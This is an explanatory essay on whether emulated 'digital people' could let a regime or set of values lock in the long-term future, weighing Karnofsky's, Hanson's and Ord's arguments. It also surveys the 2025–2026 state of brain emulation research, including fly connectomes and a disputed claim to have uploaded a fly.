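# Digital people and whether their emergence could lock in a future trajectory

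## What are digital people, and what does it mean to lock in a future?

Digital people are hypothetical persons who run as software. In the central case, each one is a detailed simulation of a particular human brain, with a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Nobody can make one today. Discussions of the very long-term future include them because a society of digital people might be far more stable than any human society so far. Its founders might be able to settle who rules or which values prevail for millions of years or more. Fixing the future in this way is usually called lock-in.

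Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) from a simulation of you. It reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual computer with an inbox just as you would react to the real things. Its environment is software too. Programmers work out which light and sound signals a person would receive in a given place and send those signals to the simulated brain. Karnofsky also wrote a short dialogue, *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, for people who find this hard to picture. In it, Alice goes to a clinic where staff anaesthetise her, then remove, slice and scan her brain. She wakes on a mountainside without her chronic back pain and later talks to an old friend by video call. The friend thinks Alice has died, but Alice feels more as if she has moved to another country.

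What happened to Alice is called whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure and function into a computer closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. Older texts use the terms "upload" and "mind uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting person an "em". "Digital person" is a broader term. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* (2021) describes mind uploads as one form of digital person and says there could be others that are not copied from a brain and do not much resemble present-day humans. He thinks most of what he says would apply to roughly any digital entity that has the moral value of a person and can deal with its surroundings at least as skilfully as people do now. He uses uploads in his examples because they are the easiest kind to imagine.

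### What software allows that a body does not

The later arguments about lock-in depend on several differences between digital people and biological humans. The most basic is copying. Anyone with access to the software could duplicate a digital person as quickly and exactly as any other program. Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that the two minds are identical at the moment of copying, then grow apart as their experiences differ. Some copies might be temporary. In Karnofsky's second sketch, a person wakes alone in a hotel room and learns from a video call with himself that he is the copy, and that his job is to write half of a report so the two of them can meet a work deadline.

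Digital people could also run at different speeds. According to *Book Review: Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), an em with enough hardware could live through a century in one week of calendar time, about 5,200 times human speed, while an em that wanted to save on hardware could live through one week in a century. Karnofsky mentions speeds of thousands or perhaps millions of times the human rate, so a great deal of social history could fit into a few calendar years.

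Hanson observed that if the hardware lets an operator read out the current state of a simulated brain and write it back in, people could keep backups and restore one after an accident. The same operation can also reset a person to an earlier condition, discarding whatever has happened since. The Slate Star Codex review illustrates how routine this might become. In its example, a hospital lets an em surgeon have one good night's sleep and saves the result. It runs that copy until it tires, deletes it, and loads the rested version for the next operation instead of letting the surgeon sleep again.

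Digital people need not age physically or die as long as someone keeps their hardware running, but their minds might still deteriorate. Hanson warned that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or slowly lose the ability to learn. A society that wanted its members to stay as they were would therefore probably also need to restore them from saved states.

Finally, someone controls a digital person's surroundings. In Karnofsky's sketch, the temporary copy can leave his hotel room, but his world ends after a few blocks. Digital people who controlled their own virtual environment could rid themselves of hunger, disease and pain, and make physical violence there impossible. If another party controlled the environment, Karnofsky writes, that party "could have almost unlimited control over them". The same technology allows either outcome, depending on who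 has access to the software and the machines.

Copying, pausing and restoring a mind does not require anyone to understand it. Hanson compared making an upload to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. So early digital people might be easy to copy and reset even while their characters remained very hard to change. In Karnofsky's example, Alice can order a new body whenever she likes, but nobody may know what to change in a simulated brain to make her more charming.

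### From uploads to digital people

In his 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson supposed that computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone could write software with human intelligence. Researchers might meanwhile learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. They could then take a brain apart, record the state of each unit and its connections, and rebuild the whole as a program without understanding much about how its larger organisation works.

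He expected nearly the opposite of lock-in. Uploads would copy themselves in great numbers, those with the most productive values would multiply fastest, and Darwinian selection would once again become "a powerful force in human history". He reasoned partly that copying passes values from "parent" to "child" far more reliably than upbringing does. The later argument for lock-in also relies on faithful copying, which speeds up selection when many kinds of mind compete to be copied but preserves a set of values when one party decides who gets copied.

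Work on the technology proceeded separately from these social questions. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, set out a roadmap for the field after a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Brain emulation roadmap*, the participants avoided socioeconomic consequences and philosophical issues. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, lists Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord among the contributors, and both discussed these subjects at length elsewhere.

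Hanson expanded on the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes the economy and daily life of a world of ems in great detail, including their swear words. He still assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI. He had modest confidence in the details. The Slate Star Codex review quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% in any case.

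Karnofsky acknowledges that the book inspired much of his own piece, though he finds it too specific in many places and doubts that a real world of digital people would much resemble the one it describes. His piece appeared on 27 July 2021 as the third in a series arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. He shifted the emphasis from wages and competition to control of the virtual environment, and to what a government with that control could make permanent. He returned to this part of the argument that November in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, where he called his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it was based on no in-depth technical report, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

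### What Karnofsky assumes about them

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that digital people are conscious, that they have human rights, and that they can do most of the things humans can. The assumption about abilities is the least troublesome, if the technology exists at all. A digital person could write memos and take video calls from a bare virtual office, or steer a robot body using cameras and microphones. The assumption about rights is a moral claim. In his table comparing digital people with normal humans, he writes that digital people "should have human rights". He does not assume that any law would protect them, and he describes how quickly things could turn dystopian if whoever owned a server could run anyone on it.

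Whether digital people would be conscious is contested. The *Digital People FAQ* gives two thought experiments to support the view that they would be. In the first, somebody replaces the neurons in Karnofsky's brain one at a time with electronic devices that receive and send exactly the same signals. His behaviour cannot change, because the outputs stay the same. If his experience were growing dimmer, he would notice and might mention it, which would be a change in behaviour. He concludes that it does not grow dimmer. In the second, he talks to a digital copy of himself who insists on being conscious, for the same reasons he would give. He sees no rational basis for trusting his own reasoning and dismissing the copy's.

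Both arguments assume, as he says openly, that consciousness, whatever it is, is what causes people to say they are conscious. Someone who rejects this premise can accept every claim about the copy's behaviour and still doubt that it feels anything. In 1994, Hanson had left the question largely open, remarking that an upload must act as if it feels, so many people will believe it does.

Karnofsky also cites the PhilPapers Surveys of philosophers, in which 56.5% endorsed physicalism (the view that everything, including the mind, is physical) and 27.1% endorsed non-physicalism. He expects the vast majority of the physicalists to accept that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious, but this is his impression of the field, and the figures he cites do not measure it. A physicalist can consistently hold that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, though Karnofsky regards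 that position as fringe.

Much of the argument holds even if digital people would not be conscious. They would still work, and they would still believe they were conscious, because they would be simulations of people who believe this. They could still seek to spread through space and found stable communities around their values, and their numbers and productivity would probably let them decide how biological humans lived. Lock-in therefore does not depend on digital people being conscious. Less would be at stake if they were not, because they could not suffer under a bad regime, though the biological humans living alongside them could.

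### Three meanings of lock-in

In his November 2021 piece, Karnofsky defines lock-in as a state in which key features of society, such as who is in power or which religions and ideologies are dominant, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite state, in which these features keep changing over decades, centuries or millennia, dynamism.

Ord defines lock-in by what people are able to do. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, he describes existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which includes both human extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia. He says lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman quote this definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) before explaining why they prefer a different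 one.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in terms of predictability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still has to treat the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. To count, this has to last for at least millions of years, but not for ever.

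Karnofsky's and Ord's definitions of lock-in differ on whether a constitution is locked in if people can amend it but never want to. Suppose a simple majority in a world state could change any article on any day, but the citizens are content and, given the sort of people they are, always will be. If the constitution lasts a billion years, this is lock-in by Karnofsky's definition, even though the citizens could have amended it. Read literally, Ord's definition excludes this case because they could still change everything.

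That answer is harder to apply if the founders designed the citizens to be fond of the constitution. The citizens would have the votes to repeal it but would never want to, and it is hard to say whether they can change it. Finnveden and colleagues say they dropped the definition because of this sort of difficulty. Ord would probably not call such a society free of lock-in. According to Formation Research's summary in *What is lock-in?*, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, dystopias that a small group enforces on the rest, and dystopias that the inhabitants desire because they are misguided. Designed citizens under a bad constitution would fit the last category fairly well.

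For Finnveden and colleagues, whether adopting the constitution locked it in depends on what might have happened instead. Its adoption locked it in if several rival constitutions had a real chance beforehand and almost none afterwards. If every plausible history would have led to the same text, adopting it locked in nothing, however long it lasts, because there was little uncertainty to remove. Lock-in also doesn't require a feature to stay the same. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of a contest between the United States and China to become the sole global power. The outcome could still shape how well the long run goes even if the winner's system of government changed dramatically over the following ages.

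MacAskill thinks the 2022 definition is the best available. He objects that definitions requiring escape to be impossible miss rulers who could change their society at any time but never do, which he regards as one of the central cases. Definitions based on duration, by contrast, include too much. Formation Research calls a feature locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, over a long interval. It accepts that the Great Wall of China therefore qualifies, so it has to add separately that the features worth worrying about are things like values and power structures. Applying the error bounds to a constitution also requires deciding how many amendments would make it a different constitution.

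Defining lock-in by prediction also has drawbacks. As the paper that proposes the definition notes, it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. A constitution that citizens still endorse after ten thousand years of free debate gets the same label as one whose founders engineered the endorsement. The definition also sets no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so lock-in becomes a matter of degree.

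The definition affects what a defender of the lock-in argument has to show. Under Ord's definition, they must show that barriers would defeat people who wanted change. Finnveden and colleagues' definition requires only good grounds for predicting that nobody with power will want change. Those grounds could come from the design of the digital citizens as easily as from restrictions built into the server.

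## How are digital people supposed to lead to lock-in?

Karnofsky's case relies mainly on restrictions built into the server. In his July 2021 piece, he makes this case with a short story about one community of digital people. In the November piece, he considers more generally why no ruler has ever made a regime permanent, and whether technology could change that.

### How a regime could make itself permanent

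In Karnofsky's account, a community of digital people first forms its own government, either by overpowering the government it already lives under or by getting that government's consent. Consent is plausible in his account. The *Digital People FAQ* describes a deliberately optimistic start, in which far-sighted regulators give digital people full legal rights from the beginning. Each person has a prepaid contract guaranteeing that the server company will run them for a long time, say until 100 years after the birth of the human they were copied from. The company cannot significantly alter their surroundings without their agreement, and must stop running anyone who asks it to. The same regulators let large groups of digital people found virtual states, which can set and change their own rules and so could presumably abolish these protections.

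In the story, the new government turns authoritarian and repeals its citizens' basic rights. Its leader wants to keep either himself or a favoured ideology in power for ever. Human governments have gone this far many times, but this leader can also rewrite the world the citizens live in, either by gaining access to the source code or by using robots to alter the server physically. After that, certain facts about the society cannot change. For example, if someone is about to replace the leader, the software blocks the action or returns the environment to an earlier state.

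Karnofsky gave a more concrete example in an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. A president wants his digital copy to be president too, so he programs the environment to reset every time the copy loses an election. The software could also respond to any unexpected error by going back one step and rerunning the simulation.

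If the software only blocks a change, the citizens know that they failed and can try something else. If it resets them along with their surroundings, they forget the attempt, so they could vote the president out repeatedly without knowing it. Either method requires the software to detect a forbidden change. That is fairly easy for an election result, but Karnofsky's other example, a change in which religion is dominant, is much harder to define in code. He does not discuss how a program would detect it.

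People outside the server could still destroy, hack or alter it. Karnofsky responds that the server might end up light-years from anyone who would want to interfere, because digital people can live anywhere a computer can run and a growing population could spread far beyond the solar system. But distance would protect the regime only after a long period of expansion. If a dictator rewrote a server on Earth in the early years, outsiders could easily reach it, and in his story Karnofsky does not explain how the regime would survive until it is remote.

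One frozen community would not settle the future for everybody else, but the interview also describes a version with a wider reach. Someone sends out a space probe that builds a virtual civilisation in another solar system, and the computers there build further computers. Whoever programs the probe could require all of these settlements to protect human rights, or to keep a particular person as president, and that choice might hold for billions of years. They could also launch a copy of today's civilisation with no such instructions and let it develop freely. Lock-in of this kind requires no coup, because a few people can write the rules into the code before the settlements exist.

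Karnofsky thinks a fair and prosperous civilisation committed to freedom could also use the technique to stop any dictator from gaining power, and so keep its good qualities for a very long time. He still finds lock-in scary by default, and warns that using it hastily could leave a huge population stuck in a dysfunctional world.

### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies as they were forever. Some elected governments might also have made parts of their constitutions permanent if they could have. In November 2021, Karnofsky listed six reasons why none of them succeeded, and argued that technology could greatly weaken or remove five of the six.

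The first obstacle to lock-in is that powerful people age and die. They can try to hand over to children or allies, but a lot changes in each handover, and there are many handovers over a very long period. Digital people need not die, so the same group could rule its part of the galaxy indefinitely. Karnofsky adds that sufficiently advanced science could probably end ageing in biological humans too.

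The rest of the population also changes, as each generation replaces the last and brings different values. Karnofsky thinks this has been quite a big cause of social change so far. A very productive digital population might soon fill its region's capacity. With no deaths to make room for newcomers, its membership might then stay the same, or change only in small and controlled ways. This assumes that nobody deletes existing residents to free up hardware for new ones, which whoever runs the server would decide.

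Karnofsky uses "chaos" to mean that governments have never been able to see or control most of what happens in the societies they officially run. Technology has already extended their reach, and he expects an explosion of scientific progress to extend it much further. Digital people are his extreme case, because whoever controls their server could also watch everything they do. Natural events, such as a change in climate or a shortage of resources, have also disrupted societies. He argues that better technology could make such disruptions extremely rare, and that digital people need so little that they might not run short of anything for billions of years.

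Finally, most present-day governments do not want to keep things as they are. Elected officials see themselves as answering to large populations whose lives they are trying to improve. Karnofsky expects improvement to slow eventually, once people have far more control over the world and less is left to improve. Some government might then prefer to lock in the existing state of things. This point is weaker than his others, because running out of improvements would remove one reason to change without giving a government any reason to forbid change. The other obstacles he lists, death, turnover, chaos and natural events, frustrate rulers who already want permanence.

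Karnofsky thinks the rulers could suppress these five causes of change for billions of years if enough of society were digital. They could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo any alteration, a method engineers call error correction.

His list may also be incomplete. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues listed past sources of instability that included ageing and death and intervention from abroad, as Karnofsky's list does, but also technological or societal changes that favour new values, which Karnofsky does not list separately. A farming society that industrialises may come to value different things without a ruler dying or anyone setting out to reform it. Karnofsky's expectation that progress will tail off suggests a reply, since a society that has already made most of the discoveries open to it would face fewer such shocks. That reply would not apply to a regime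 that locked itself in early, while science was still advancing quickly.

The sixth cause is competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still face an attack from outside, and better technology would not obviously help, because the attackers would have it too. Digital societies could fight one another, or negotiate under threat of war. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had raised this objection to the July piece. Karnofsky concedes that competition might keep the world changing indefinitely, but he suggests several ways the competition might end, for instance if the first country to develop sufficiently advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead.

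### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky expects one of three kinds of future, or a mixture of them, depending on which of these causes survive. In what he calls full discretionary lock-in, a government, a coalition or the parties to a negotiated settlement indefinitely fix whatever features of their society they choose, such as a dictatorship or a bill of rights. This requires essentially all six causes of change to disappear and the people in charge to want permanence.

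In the future Karnofsky calls "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry continues after the other causes of change have gone. Digital beings control everything about their surroundings except each other. The most ambitious, productive, hard-working and aggressive of them would tend to spread at the expense of the rest, until most of the galaxy belonged to beings that might do little except strive for resources. He thinks something like this is implied by Hanson's own criticism, in which the population keeps growing until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time to survive.

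Whether this second future counts as lock-in depends on the definition. Rulers and ideologies could change constantly, so it would not be lock-in as Karnofsky defines it. An observer could still predict what sort of beings would fill the galaxy and how they would spend their time. If that had been uncertain beforehand, this future could count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, even though nobody had planned it. Hanson's objection may therefore rule out the dictator in Karnofsky's story but leave the distant future no more open.

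Karnofsky calls the remaining possibility true dynamism. In this future, nobody fixes society's features and competition does not push society towards a predictable end, so important and surprising things keep happening. He suggests that people might have to preserve this state deliberately, with measures that prevent the other two futures and enforce some diversity, "and even randomness". These measures would have to last as long as the dynamism they protect, so such a society might need at least one permanent rule against making anything else permanent. Karnofsky does not discuss this difficulty.

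Karnofsky uses the three futures to explain why this century could matter so much. Suppose that all three look equally likely today, that events this century decide which one comes about, and that the result is true dynamism, followed by billions of years of fascinating history. He would still say that establishing this open world was, in an important sense, the most significant development of all, because either of the other futures could have shaped civilisation across the galaxy instead. His claim therefore requires only a serious chance that lock-in begins this century, because people alive now would then have an opportunity to prevent it.

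But the decision has to last. If a society that was open in 2100 could still lock itself in around the year 5000, this century would not have settled the matter. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Karnofsky himself holds that open societies keep getting new chances to close themselves. An open world would be a lasting result of this century only if its founders also found a way to keep it open.

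### What remains if lock-in is impossible

Karnofsky separates two claims in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, a note on his blog Cold Takes. The more modest claim is that this is the most important century for humanity, because humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events. The stronger claim is that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in our galaxy. This claim depends on civilisations with locked-in values spreading and lasting for billions of years.

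He gives the modest claim at least a 50% chance of being true and the stronger claim at least 25%, assuming that this century brings AI capable of automating scientific and technological progress, which he calls PASTA. He says he does not mean these figures to be precise, and he derives neither from a model. They do show that he considers lock-in a serious possibility, but not the expected result, even in a world transformed by advanced AI.

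In the November piece, Karnofsky considers a scenario without lock-in but with everything else unchanged. AI still sets off an explosion in science, and digital people, or AI systems pursuing goals of their own, still end up running the world. But nothing about that world is permanent, and billions of years of unpredictable developments lie ahead. He thinks this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very different, which is enough to support the modest claim. He also says he cares more about whether his series draws attention to badly neglected issues than about whether its title is literally true.

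For this reason he does not regard lock-in as the weakest point of the series. He thinks the weakest point is the one he describes in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*. AI might do only 99% of the work that scientific and technological progress requires, and the missing part might hold back the rest. If so, the world might not change very fast or very much, which would undermine both of his claims.

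Dropping lock-in weakens his argument more than he acknowledges in the November piece. In the Cold Takes note, he considers the objection that earlier centuries also influenced everything that followed. He replies that their effects were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of people who act close to the handover. This is a fair answer for the period just after the handover, but if billions of unpredictable years follow, the effects of this century's choices should become chaotic too. Without lock-in, people alive today might greatly influence how the age after humans begins but have very little influence over its later course.

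### The argument as six premises

Karnofsky never sets his argument out formally. The version in which a government of digital people makes itself permanent, and so helps to settle the long-run future, needs roughly these premises:

1. People can build digital people, and can do so early enough for this century to matter. Karnofsky argues for this, but only in general terms. He points out that brains already do what a digital person would have to do, and he knows of no reason why a computer could not do the same. He admits that neuroscience is nowhere near ready, so he relies on advanced AI to speed up research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said Open Philanthropy had not looked into the feasibility of digital people, because its staff found the idea intuitive and had not met much resistance to it.

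2. Whoever runs a digital society can keep its important features constant. He argues for this at greatest length, through the five causes of change that technology might remove. He leaves the technical core, error correction, to Riedel's notes.

3. The rulers can find agents who will stay loyal. Karnofsky only asserts this, in a remark that powerful figures could make many copies of themselves to do the monitoring and enforcement. The nearest he comes to an argument is a footnote in the July piece on why a copy might cooperate in an experiment: it might share the original's aims, expect a reward, or think of itself as the same person. He does not ask whether this would still be true of an official who had spent centuries apart from the original.

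4. The rulers control the hardware and the software. This is also an assertion. He explains what control of a server would allow, but in the story the head of government simply gets access to the source code or to suitable robots. In the FAQ's optimistic scenario, the server belongs to a private company.

5. No outsider upsets the arrangement. He argues for this in outline and leaves the question open, since he accepts that military competition might never end.

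6. Someone with the necessary power wants a permanent regime. He gives some argument for this, from the ambitions of past dictators and from the shrinking room for improvement, and adds that over a long enough time somebody is likely to try. He grants that being able to lock in a society is not the same as choosing to.

Karnofsky concedes that his treatment of lock-in was hand-wavy and adds that he is "far from confident in the thinking here". When Robert Wiblin asked him in the interview how his wider thesis might fail, Karnofsky said one possibility was that digital people are feasible but do not have the consequences he describes.

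The two premises that he only asserts, about loyal agents and control of the machines, are the ones a would-be dictator would probably worry about first. They are also closely connected to the others. A ruler who controls the hardware could inspect the agents, restore them from an earlier state if their loyalty wavered, and reset the rest of society as well. If the ruler lost that control, the same tools would pass to whoever took over. Because much of the argument depends on who controls the computers, it would be a mistake to treat the six premises as independent and multiply their probabilities.

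Karnofsky said in the interview that his thesis about this century is not "super conjunctive", meaning that nobody has to accept ten independent claims to believe it. That is reasonable for the broad claim that advanced AI could transform the world, which could come true in many ways. The permanent dictator scenario is more demanding, because the regime could fall if any one premise failed. He relaxes the first premise in the July piece, saying that any technology would have similar consequences if it could duplicate human minds and give someone extreme control over what people experience.

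## Could digital people exist soon enough to matter?

In Karnofsky's dialogue, Alice goes straight from an operating table to a virtual mountainside. A real clinic would have to scan her brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer. Nobody has done all three well enough to make a faithful copy of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. In the *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky guesses that today's computers could run a simulated human brain, and that the hard part is observing a brain closely enough to know what to simulate. Research since 2021 largely supports both guesses.

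How faithful a copy has to be depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap distinguishes simulations, which produce the same outputs as a brain, from emulations, which produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at whatever level of biological detail their makers choose. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. An employer might be satisfied with a good imitation of a worker, but a ruler who wants his copy to govern after him needs an emulation, because the copy will face situations that nobody tested.

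### Scanning the brain

To scan a brain at the necessary resolution, technicians preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody could later compare the copy with a living original.

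Electron microscopes can locate synapses, the junctions between neurons, but their images do not identify most of the receptors there, or the channels in the cell membrane that determine how easily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue until a light microscope can pick out synapses, and preserves labels that identify particular proteins. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, related high-throughput systems have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, though at lower resolution.

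A scan of Alice would also have to capture her memories, and nobody has shown that a scan can. Carboncopies runs a journal club on this problem with a campaign of the Brain Preservation Foundation. The organisers give $25,000 awards to outstanding papers and plan a $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data. An emulation would not require decoding memories, since Hanson's point about porting a program without understanding it applies to them too. But a successful demonstration would be the first direct evidence that a scan contains what Alice would need to recognise her old friend.

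### Turning the scan into a model

A connectome can be written as a matrix whose entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, made negative if neuron j inhibits neuron i. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the matrix does not specify how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how the receiving neuron responds. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from other studies, or adjust them until the model behaves sensibly.

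The simplest approach is to assume that all neurons are alike. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this in their 2024 model of the whole fly brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks the accumulated charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same time constant. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is c × A_ij, where c is the same for the entire brain. The researchers set c by trial and error.

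Replacing such assumptions with measurements requires recordings from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow. This typically gives 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes in many neurons. The sessions last minutes or hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still. Recording alone often leaves several models that fit the data equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

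This problem gets worse in larger brains. Researchers can take as long as they need to map dead tissue, but an animal has to survive having its brain activity recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Their announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, describes a widening gap between the connectomes that researchers can map and the activity they can record. The proposed solution is to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure and molecules predict what it does, then apply the same rules to mammals.

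Nobody knows yet whether such rules would be precise enough, or which details they would need to include. Hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the slow chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond may all matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning and "functionalization", or turning the scan into a working model, as two largely independent problems. A laboratory could therefore have a perfect wiring diagram of a human brain and still not know how to run it.

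### Running the model

Computing power is probably the smallest of the three problems. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates on its website that a human-scale model would need about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 10^19 calculations a second, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Research groups have already run simulations approaching this scale on large clusters of graphics processors, using very simplified neurons. Memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit such models more than calculation speed does.

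These estimates are rough. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s and the website gives 5 to 10, which is 50 to 100 times as much. The requirements also depend on how much biology the model has to include. Some experts think modelling individual neurons would be enough, while others think a faithful emulation might have to model individual molecules, which would require far more computation. Karnofsky's guess about today's hardware is reasonable if simple models of neurons are enough.

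A digital person would also have to keep learning. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on a scale that runs from no learning, through learning over seconds and days, to learning over years. A model that reproduces a brain's activity for a few seconds could score well on many tests and still be unable to hold a job or govern a country.

### From fly to mouse to human

The table below combines figures from both versions of the report, updated with the fly maps published in 2026.

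| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded individually | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half | body and nervous system together reproduce basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing and proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain | particular circuits, including some responses to visual motion |
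| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | brain and nerve cord complete | tens of thousands | whole-brain models predict some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million, roughly 1% | detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | very small areas in patients | feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

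A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, so a human has roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly. The map of a cubic millimetre of human brain is also far from complete, since proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The FlyWire consortium completed the first map of an adult fly's brain in 2024. In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published one that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many of the fly's behaviours, with no central hub in the brain directing them. A model of the brain alone would therefore leave out much of the circuitry a fly uses to walk.

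A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September, after a preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, and reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

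Doing the same for a mammal would be very expensive at recent prices. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per mapped neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a similar estimate for the mouse from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The report estimated $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so scanning one in five years would take over 40,000 microscopes working at the same speed.

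### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, and eats. A co-founder called the fly the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce multiple behaviours, and the chief executive posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

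*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how Eon Systems connected Shiu's 2024 model of the fly brain, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and an existing virtual body with 87 joints in a loop. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, or dust lands on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands towards the body and translates it into instructions such as turning, walking forward or grooming. The body's movement changes its sensory input, and the loop repeats.

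The brain model does much less than a viewer might assume. It only controls when the fly walks and which way it turns, while software already trained to imitate a fly's gait moves the legs. In its post, Eon calls the visual system's signals "somewhat decorative" because they have little effect on what the fly does. Eon's engineers decided partly by hand how neurons translate into movements, and they used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain. The model also largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

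*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the blog Preserving Hope, praises the engineering but rejects the word "upload". The essay points out that a short script could replace the connectome by making the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, so it cannot show whether the brain model does anything a fly's brain does. Shiu, who now works at Eon, partly agrees. He told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

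The same problem affected a wave of amateur demonstrations that used the connectome to play video games after the male fly map came out. Mineault examined the fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. The fly's maker had trained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw and could not play other tracks.

### Does the wiring determine behaviour?

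Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested how much researchers can conclude from a virtual fly that walks. Her team connected a virtual fly's body to a simulation of a worm's nervous system and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The resulting "digital sphinx" learned to walk, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience centre, told The Transmitter that almost any random network might do the same if connected to the body in this way.

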